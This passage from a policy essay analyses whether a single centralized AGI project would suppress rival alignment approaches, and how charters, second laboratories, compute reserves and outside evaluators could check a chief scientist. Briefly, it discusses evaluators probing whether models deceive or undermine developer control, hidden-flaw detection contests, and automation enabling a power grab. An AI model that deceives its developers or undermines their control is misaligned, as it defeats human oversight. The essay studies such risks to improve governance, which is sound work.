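The European Union has announced a related initiative, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank behind the blueprint, says the initiative could become the research hub of a CERN for AI if the Commission designs it properly. The Science|Business opinion piece *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of what Europe needs.

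Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team (Kannegieter, 2024, *AI Timelines and National Security*), expects the United States government to take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028. In "The Project," part IV of *Situational Awareness*, he imagines the leading companies merging more or less voluntarily and a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site. He wants a chain of command that can decide, for example, whether ambiguous alignment measurements justify delaying a training run by three months. He doesn't say who would choose the measurements, and he admits that hardly anyone has worked out how to organize such a project.

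Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argues against putting all work on AI under one authority. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he proposes a network of independent nonprofit laboratories in several democracies, which would pursue different approaches and share results with each other but not with the public. He compares a dictator to a learning system that considers only one interpretation of its data, and a democracy to one that weighs every plausible interpretation. But an umbrella organization would set safety standards for all the laboratories and might pool their computing power, so it could become a hub itself.

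*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by the research organization Forethought, concludes with great uncertainty that one project would probably be worse than several, mainly because it would concentrate power. It gives research diversity much less attention, noting that fewer projects could mean less innovation and fewer experts able to expose malpractice.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours a project run by a coalition of democracies, in which the United States would have 52 percent of the votes. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. The list of major decisions includes "alignment targets", the basic rules for how a model should behave, but doesn't include the methods for making a model follow those rules. If the choice of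 methods counts as an ordinary decision, the United States could make it alone.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) makes the most direct recommendation, which is to give each alignment agenda the project pursues its own team, because nobody knows which will work. The teams would meet regularly to compare results and could merge if one direction looked especially promising. Someone would still have to decide which agendas get a team and when to merge teams. A leader who merged them after a few encouraging results could repeat the mistake of the researchers in the bandit models, who all settle on one method too soon.

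| Proposal | Who chooses the direction | Provision for rival approaches | Could outsiders train frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Not specified | Several laboratories, as a fallback | No |
| CERN for AI (Petropoulos and colleagues) | Director of research | Autonomous programmes | Yes |
| US project (Situational Awareness) | Not specified | None specified | Unlikely, since the leading companies would merge |
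| Laboratory network (Bengio) | Each laboratory | Independent laboratories | Yes, under regulation |
| International project (Forethought) | Not specified | Possibly several contractors | Not in member countries |
| US project (Hastings-Woodhouse) | Not specified | One team for each agenda | Perhaps not, if the government took most of the chips |

### Leaving for another laboratory

Researchers who dislike a laboratory's direction can now leave and compete with it, an option they would lose if outsiders could not train frontier models. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI over disagreements about its direction and founded Anthropic in 2021. Paul Christiano left OpenAI the same year and started the Alignment Research Center to work on more theoretical problems. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, left in May 2024 and announced his company Safe Superintelligence the following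 month. In late 2025 Yann LeCun said he was leaving Meta to start a company that would pursue an alternative to large language models, which he doubts can lead to human-level intelligence.

Christiano needed mainly colleagues and time, but Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence also needed investors and chips. Under MAGIC, neither company could legally have trained a frontier model. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers think OpenAI used to train GPT-4. They also proposed non-compete clauses that would keep former staff from working on similar AI projects, which might have stopped even Christiano. Aschenbrenner likewise expects "reduced freedom to leave".

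A government could produce much the same result without a ban. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act might allow the US government to take so much computing hardware that nobody else could train a frontier model. The Act lets the government direct supplies for national defence, but people dispute how far it goes.

The earlier example of 100 researchers shows how much leaving can raise the chance of success. Approach A had a 60 percent chance of being the workable one, and B had a 40 percent chance. Suppose 20 researchers prefer B, but their director allows only A. If they stay and work on A, the chance of success is 59 percent. If they leave and work on B with equally good equipment, it is 80 percent. This assumes that everyone adopts B if it works, but the researchers' former employer may be slow to do so.

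When dissenters leave, the original laboratory can also get worse. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organization's decline may be the first to leave, so it loses its best critics. The laboratory's remaining staff may agree more and notice fewer of its mistakes.

Employees can sometimes reverse a decision just by threatening to leave. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back in charge within a week. They were able to overrule the board, which had formal control, because Microsoft was ready to hire them, though they were defending a leader rather than a minority approach.

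### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) within four years. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a person at alignment research, then run it with large amounts of computing power. OpenAI promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then.

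The promise was smaller than it may sound, because it didn't cover chips OpenAI acquired later. If the company's computing power had tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 total would have been about 7 percent of what it had after one year and 2 percent after two. Even so, *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never came close to getting its share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests.

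Sutskever and Leike had resigned earlier that month. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups, which it described as a way to integrate their work more deeply.

If the departing staff are right, managers gave the team's approach lower priority than other work when they assigned chips. As far as the public record shows, nobody prohibited or refuted the approach. Most of the evidence comes from one side, and it doesn't show that OpenAI's leaders preferred a rival approach to alignment. But it does show how leaders can weaken a research programme while still officially supporting it.

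Within two weeks of leaving OpenAI, Leike joined Anthropic to continue similar research. The approach survived because another company had computing power and wanted to use it for this research. If there had been only one AGI project, the same decisions about computing power might have ended the work.

### When AI systems do the research

A single project might also hand much of its research to AI systems, as the Superalignment team planned to do. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that the project's board limit these systems' authority, and that the project plan in advance how to use them to improve safety.

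Thousands of copies of one model could widen a leader's search for ideas. Suppose each attempt by the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a particular useful idea. A small human team might never think of it, but 10,000 attempts by the model would have a 63 percent chance of producing it. But if training has left the model unable to produce the idea, more attempts won't help.

Copies add much less when they judge ideas, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two copies' errors is 0.2, the average of 1,000 copies' judgements is only about as accurate as the average of five independent ones, and adding more copies never makes it more accurate than that. A leader who sees 1,000 favourable reports might greatly overestimate how much evidence she has. Shared AI advice also made research practices less diverse in simulations by Fazelpour and colleagues.

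A further problem is particular to alignment. If a project uses its preferred alignment method to train the AIs that do its research, those AIs will help to evaluate the alternatives. Any flaw the method left in them could affect their judgement of the method. They might miss the same flaw in newer models, or mark down a rival approach that would have revealed it.

Automation could nevertheless make it easier to keep unpopular approaches going. A director could assign a thousand copies of an AI researcher to one without moving anyone off the approach she favours. But the copies would compete with the training of the next model for computing power, which she also allocates.

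Human staff would have less influence too. The threat by OpenAI's employees worked because the company needed them. Aschenbrenner writes that once AI has automated most of a laboratory's jobs, a chief executive could even seize political power without the employees' cooperation. That executive would hardly need their agreement to drop an alignment approach. The AIs doing the research might object, but they couldn't leave to found a competitor.

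Mistakes would also have larger consequences if research accelerated. Aschenbrenner imagines AI systems making ten years of progress in one. NASA took 19 months to adopt Houbolt's route to the Moon after first rejecting it. A project that took as long to change its approach would do almost 16 years' worth of research in that time if it worked at ten times today's pace. Evidence against its approach might arrive sooner as well, but people would still need time to understand and act on it.

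### The case for one leadership

Competition can entrench an approach just as a director can. Bengio points out that an AI system that can't act on its own is safer but has far fewer commercial uses. Hausenloy and colleagues expect competition to favour unsafe systems, because safer designs cost more or do less. Companies therefore have a reason to prefer alignment methods that suit the products they already sell. A single project could fund a slower approach and let its teams share results that competing companies would keep secret. If it was well ahead of its rivals, it could also pause development to test a doubtful method. In its international plan, Forethought describes the ability to pause for even a few months as potentially very valuable.

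More projects also mean more chances for something to go badly wrong. If five projects each have an independent 10 percent chance of releasing a catastrophically misaligned system, the chance that at least one does is 41 percent. A biologist who backs the wrong theory mostly wastes time and money, but a single alignment failure could be irreversible. This is a strong reason to limit who can build and release very capable systems, but a much weaker reason to limit the number of alignment approaches, since one project can employ ten teams with different ideas, and ten companies can all use the same method.

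Forethought questioned in 2024 how much a single Western project would reduce racing. Teams inside it might still compete, and China might speed up in response. Competition also gives companies some incentive to behave well. For example, they may publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, and they may scrutinize each other's systems.

Forethought also argues that a single project could more easily abandon its internal checks on power, because those checks would depend on policy rather than on competitors. A promise to fund rival alignment approaches would have the same weakness. OpenAI apparently broke such a promise within a year, even though competitors were ready to hire the people it disappointed.

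Forethought mentions a possible compromise in which the central project would do only the initial training and safety testing. It would then have to share models almost as good as its best with several companies, which could adapt and sell them. Outsiders could try alignment methods applied after the initial training, but not ones that require a different kind of model from the start.

### How far the evidence from academic science applies

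Command would probably matter more than any other channel, but it is the one academic science offers the least evidence about. Azoulay and colleagues attributed the rise in outsiders' papers after a star's death mostly to the end of deterrence. A project director doesn't need to deter anyone, because she can assign people to other work. The study's estimate therefore doesn't show how much her orders would suppress, and a closed project would have few outsiders ready to move in after she left. The Superalignment team and the earlier case histories are closer comparisons, but they are few and support different conclusions. Oppenheimer used a director's authority to abandon his preferred bomb design within about three months.

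The evidence on funding applies better to an AGI project. Dutch researchers who narrowly won an early grant later won more funding than those who narrowly missed out, although the effect looked much smaller elsewhere. An AGI project could give early winners a larger advantage because computing power directly affects results. Suppose that each tenfold increase in computing power raises a method's test score by ten points. A team with 90 percent of the chips would then score about 9.5 points higher than a team with 10 percent, even if their methods were equally good. If the director gave more chips to the higher-scoring team, the gap would grow. She could prevent this by comparing methods at equal computing power, which is easier for her than for a funder of separate universities. But the losing team would have no other funder to approach.

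Deference to the leader's opinion probably carries over to a single AGI project too. In the experiments on peer review, reviewers favoured famous authors who had no power over them. A project's staff depend on their director for promotion, so they have more reason to agree with her. But the reviewers spent a short time on unfamiliar papers, while the staff might work on one approach for years and know its faults better than she does. Some deference is likely given the experiments, but they can't show how much would remain after years of work on the approach.

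Because of secrecy, MAGIC is hardest to compare with a university field in how results circulate. In a university field, everybody can read a star scientist's papers. MAGIC's scientists would work in separate compartments, so most might learn about other teams' results only through their leaders. Judging by the network models, this separation could help, because one team's bad luck wouldn't discourage the rest. But if the leaders passed on only their own conclusions, the teams would have to rely on opinions instead of data. Secrecy could also limit ideas from outside. The newcomers who entered biomedical subfields after a star's death often brought ideas from elsewhere, which they could do because the subfield's questions were public. People outside MAGIC might not even know which problems remained unsolved.

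No study measures the combined effect of all four channels, and researchers can't calculate it by adding up the academic estimates, because these count different things, such as papers, grants and reviewers' recommendations. The channels also reinforce each other. A researcher who trusts the director's judgement may never ask for the computing power needed to test whether the director is wrong, and if the director's approach fails in secret, no outsider will know to try another. Almost all the academic estimates come from fields in which a dissenter could move to another employer or funder, so they may understate a leader's influence where dissenters can't do so.

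## Checks on a chief scientist and their record

Researchers who can't take their approach to another employer need protection from within the project or from whoever oversees it. Governments and laboratories have tried several ways to limit research leaders. Some give a rival approach its own people or money, while others give someone outside the leader's control the power to inspect or stop her work. Few of these checks were designed to protect minority approaches, so their record is only a rough guide to how well they would do so.

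### A second laboratory

A director can end work on an idea by assigning nobody to it. A second laboratory removes that power if it has its own leader, staff, equipment and budget, and if someone with authority over both is willing to use its results.

The United States set up rival laboratories to design nuclear weapons. Edward Teller, a physicist who wanted to develop the hydrogen bomb faster, left Los Alamos in 1951 after clashing with its director, Norris Bradbury, and campaigned for a second laboratory. Oppenheimer and the Atomic Energy Commission's other scientific advisers opposed the idea, but the Air Force supported it, and the Commission opened the laboratory at Livermore, California, in September 1952.

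Los Alamos exploded the first full-scale hydrogen device within two months, before Livermore had tested anything. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, fizzled, and one left much of its steel tower standing. In 1954, a larger Livermore device fell far short of its predicted power. The Commission kept funding Livermore anyway. At a planning meeting in 1956, the Los Alamos representative was more cautious than Livermore about what was possible, but by 1960 Livermore had produced a warhead light enough for the Navy's Polaris submarine missile.

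The competition had drawbacks. Engineers later found a faulty safety mechanism in many of the early Polaris warheads, and the country now had two institutions with an interest in more designs and more tests. Teller was a star scientist with powerful friends, so Livermore's example doesn't show that a second laboratory will help an obscure dissenter.

The physics laboratory CERN checks results by duplicating experiments. ATLAS and CMS are two detectors at its Large Hadron Collider, with different magnets and separate teams of about 3,000 scientists each. The materials for each detector cost roughly 500 million Swiss francs. In July 2012 both teams announced that they had found a new particle, the Higgs boson, at about the same mass. Their agreement made the claim much harder to doubt.

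In December 2015 ATLAS and CMS both reported hints of another particle, and theorists wrote about 500 papers to explain them. The hints disappeared the next year when more data arrived. Two teams can both be misled by chance or by a flaw they share. Suppose each of two alignment teams wrongly approves an unsafe method 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will approve it 1 percent of the time. If half of each team's errors come from a flaw that fools both, both will approve it about 5 percent of the time. ATLAS and CMS also depend on the same collider, so neither can show whether physicists should have built a different machine.

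### A budget the leader can't reassign

A cheaper check is to reserve part of the budget for rival approaches, so that a leader can't take their funding for her own. Somebody else then has to choose the recipients. A US law of 1982 required large federal research agencies to set aside a small share of their outside research spending for small companies, and by 2017 that share had reached 3.2 percent. In *Financing Innovation*, the economist Sabrina Howell (2017) compared companies just above and just below the cutoff for these awards at the Department of Energy. A first award of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later attracting venture capital, but a second award several times as large had little effect. Critics complain that some companies depend on such awards and rarely sell anything.

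This set-aside protects a type of company rather than a research approach, and agency officials still choose the topics. A reserve also works only if its recipients can use it without the leader's permission. OpenAI promised computing power to its Superalignment team, but if the press reports are right, the team still had to ask managers for its share.

### Outside scientific review

Outside reviewers limit a leader's control over what her superiors and the public hear. At CERN, the Council represents the member states, controls the budget and chooses the Director-General. It also appoints the scientists on the Scientific Policy Committee, which judges the scientific merit of the programme the Director-General proposes and reports to the Council through its chair. The committee does much of its work in private, and its influence comes more from advising the Council, which can overrule the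 Director-General, than from publishing.

CERN's Director-General, Luciano Maiani, made the laboratory's hardest decision of this kind while its expert committees were divided. In 2000, experiments at an older collider, LEP, found hints of the Higgs boson just before the collider was due to close, and many physicists wanted another year of data. Maiani closed LEP to avoid delaying the Large Hadron Collider, and the Council let his decision stand. He turned out to be right, since the Higgs boson was too heavy for LEP to produce.

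Publication matters more when the people above the director share her view or don't want to intervene. The Human Brain Project changed its governance after scientists publicly criticized it. Reviewers of an AGI project would need the right to publish and to report directly to its board, because the most important evidence might be secret. Blinded review would help less in such a small field.

### Separating choice from judgement

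NASA's loss of the space shuttle Columbia shows why the person who chooses an approach shouldn't also decide whether it is good enough. In January 2003, a piece of foam struck the shuttle's wing during launch. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit, but mission managers stopped the request. Columbia broke up on its return on February 1, killing all seven astronauts.

The accident investigators found that the NASA managers responsible for cost and schedule also controlled the technical requirements and could waive them. They recommended an independent technical authority with its own funding. Under the system the agency adopted, a manager who wants to depart from a requirement must ask an engineer or safety official outside her chain of command. If they disagree, the dispute goes up the hierarchy, as far as NASA's head if necessary.

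In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might break off again. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, but he had to explain publicly why he was overruling named experts. They didn't appeal, because the crew could shelter at the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely. In 2009 engineers' doubts about a fuel valve delayed another launch by about a month.

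In an alignment project, the chief scientist could choose the methods while a separate team decided whether a model trained with them was safe to use. This would limit the damage from a bad choice, but it wouldn't assign anyone to work on other methods. NASA's technical authority is similarly limited, since it can reject a faulty valve but can't order a different rocket.

### Terms, removal and dissent

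A fixed term limits how long a leader can keep her position without having to defend it. CERN's Director-General serves for five years, and the Council can reappoint her. Programme managers at DARPA, the US military's agency for ambitious research, usually stay for three to five years, so new people regularly bring new projects. But turnover also means losing experience, and a manager may avoid work that won't produce results before she leaves.

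Five years may be far too long for an AGI project if AI systems greatly speed up its research. A charter could instead require the board to reconsider the director's appointment before each new generation of models. But a new director won't change much if her staff know only the old approach and secrecy keeps outsiders away.

Dissent procedures limit a manager's power to suppress bad news. An employee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can file a "differing professional opinion", which a panel of three reviews. One member is chosen from names the employee suggests, and the employee can appeal the decision. In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, used this procedure to argue that the plant should shut down until its operator showed it could withstand newly discovered earthquake risks. The panel rejected his argument, and so did the official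 who heard his appeal. Peck got a written answer from people other than his manager, but the policy did not change.

Since January 2026, California has protected some AI company employees who report catastrophic risks. An employee who thinks her company has merely chosen an unpromising alignment approach would probably struggle to use that law, because a poor research plan is neither illegal nor an immediate danger.

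### The evaluators and auditors of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. On September 29 both companies and four others signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord is voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it sets up no common auditor and specifies no single testing method.

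Anthropic has given outsiders the most access so far. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun receiving "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the team has six people and can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators with the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access still need its approval to publish.

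OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named four assessors. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| Outside group | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably its monitoring | Records and saved versions of the model from that run | After redaction |
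| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports, after redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with selected models and records | After redaction, and nothing about internal-only models |
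| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Researchers working inside OpenAI | Some findings, though OpenAI's staff are the main audience |

Critics say OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. However, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete findings, so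 OpenAI's managers can't withhold those findings from the people above them.

Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in October, and two of them believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

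The published terms do not call for evaluators to judge whether a company has chosen the right alignment approach or given alternative approaches enough computing power. The evaluators examine models, safeguards and the company's own tests, and the accord covers internal controls. Transluce and Apollo come closest to reviewing research direction, because they could find that training encourages deception or that the tests miss it. Such a finding would be evidence against the main approach, but the company would decide whether to repair that approach or try another. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions.

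METR's work on Anthropic's research shows that outside evaluators can publicly disagree with a company, but that the company can still withhold their evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this disagreement. METR's companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assessed how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown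 Calls* (2026), Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details could help others go faster and that the assessment was separate from the embedded evaluators Amodei had promised.

### A charter rule for computing power

A project's charter could protect rival approaches by reserving a share of its computing power for them, for example 20 percent, measured every month. A separate panel would decide which approaches outside the main programme receive it. An approach would count as outside if it could still succeed when the main programme's central assumption is false.

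Replacing the 100 researchers in the earlier example with 100 units of computing power gives a rough idea of this rule's value. The main approach gets either all 100 units or 80, with the other 20 going to a single rival.

| Chance that the main approach is the workable one | Success with everything on the main approach | Success with a 20 percent reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59% | 80% |
| 95% | 93% | 94% |
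| 99% | 97% | 96% |
| 60%, if each approach needs four times as much computing power | 38% | 40% |
| 95%, if each approach needs four times as much computing power | 60% | 53% |

As insurance, the reserve sacrifices little when the main approach has more computing power than it can use well, but a lot when computing power is scarce and the director is probably right. The panel also has to avoid spreading the reserve too thinly. If it divides the 20 units equally among four approaches and only one of them could work, the figure in the first row falls from 80 to 65 percent.

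The charter also has to say when the reserve for rivals should grow. Suppose an outside team hides 200 flaws in a set of models, such as a tendency to lie about one subject, and the main programme and its rivals get equal computing power to find and remove them. If a rival fixes at least 20 more flaws than the main programme, the reserve rises to 35 percent for the next year. Anthropic's researchers ran a small contest like this in 2025, in which three of four teams discovered a model's hidden aim.

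If both approaches really fix 60 percent of such flaws, luck will trigger the increase about 2 percent of the time. If the rival really fixes 80 percent, it will trigger the increase about 99 percent of the time. With only 50 flaws and the same margin of ten percentage points, luck would trigger the increase 18 percent of the time when the approaches are equally good, so a small test could shift a lot of computing power to an approach that is no better.

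A director could defeat the rule by filling the panel with allies, who might fund minor variations on her approach. The board could appoint the panel instead and exclude her recent students and coauthors, but the field is small, and even formal evaluators can have close ties to the companies they examine. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, also runs a joint business group with it. A safer design would give each of seven panel members sole control over a seventh of the reserve. If five were allies of the director, the other two would still control 5.7 percent of the project's computing power, whereas under majority rule they would control none.

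The director might also propose a test that suits her approach. A test of how politely a model refuses dangerous requests, for example, would favour training on human feedback over interpretability. The charter could let each side write half of the test and have outsiders keep the actual problems secret. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure test results are a useful guide to other settings. Even a fair test would reveal little about a theory that needs five years to mature, so the original 20 percent shouldn't depend on winning.

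Secrecy would give the director a reason to withhold models or results from the panel, so its members would need security clearance and the same access as her own staff. Each extra person with that access adds some risk of a leak. The project could keep technical details secret but still publish how much of the reserve each approach used and whether anyone had overruled the panel.

Urgency is probably the hardest excuse to resist. A director who says a competitor is a month from success will want the reserved chips, but they would help her less than she might expect. Taking the whole reserve raises her computing power from 80 to 100 units, so she can do 37.5 days of work in 30 and save about a week. The charter could allow such a loan for 30 days if the board votes for it, and require her to return what she borrowed.

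### The case against strong checks

Checks take time, and delay is dangerous if a less careful developer is close behind. If the main programme needs a fixed amount of computing, reserving 20 percent of capacity for alternatives extends a 12-month job to 15 months. Panels with a veto may also block a good change of direction. Oppenheimer reorganized Los Alamos around implosion within two weeks, and he might have taken much longer if supporters of the gun design had held a veto. A reserve or a second laboratory avoids this problem because it lets somebody try an alternative without stopping the director from changing her mind.

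Several checks can also be weaker than one if each reviewer relies on the others. Suppose one reviewer working alone would catch 80 percent of serious mistakes. If three reviewers each take less care and catch only 40 percent, together they will catch about 78 percent, assuming each misses mistakes independently of the others. The accord's internal team, outside auditor and board committee could have this problem unless each has a distinct job. When something goes wrong, it may also be hard to say who should have stopped it.

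Protected money also attracts weak work. Researchers with a guaranteed share may stop trying to persuade anyone, and a panel may keep funding an approach because ending it would mean admitting a mistake. The charter could require the panel to replace any approach that has made no progress for two years, and to give its computing power to another outside approach rather than back to the director. The time limit would have to be generous, because Livermore had three failed tests in its first two years.
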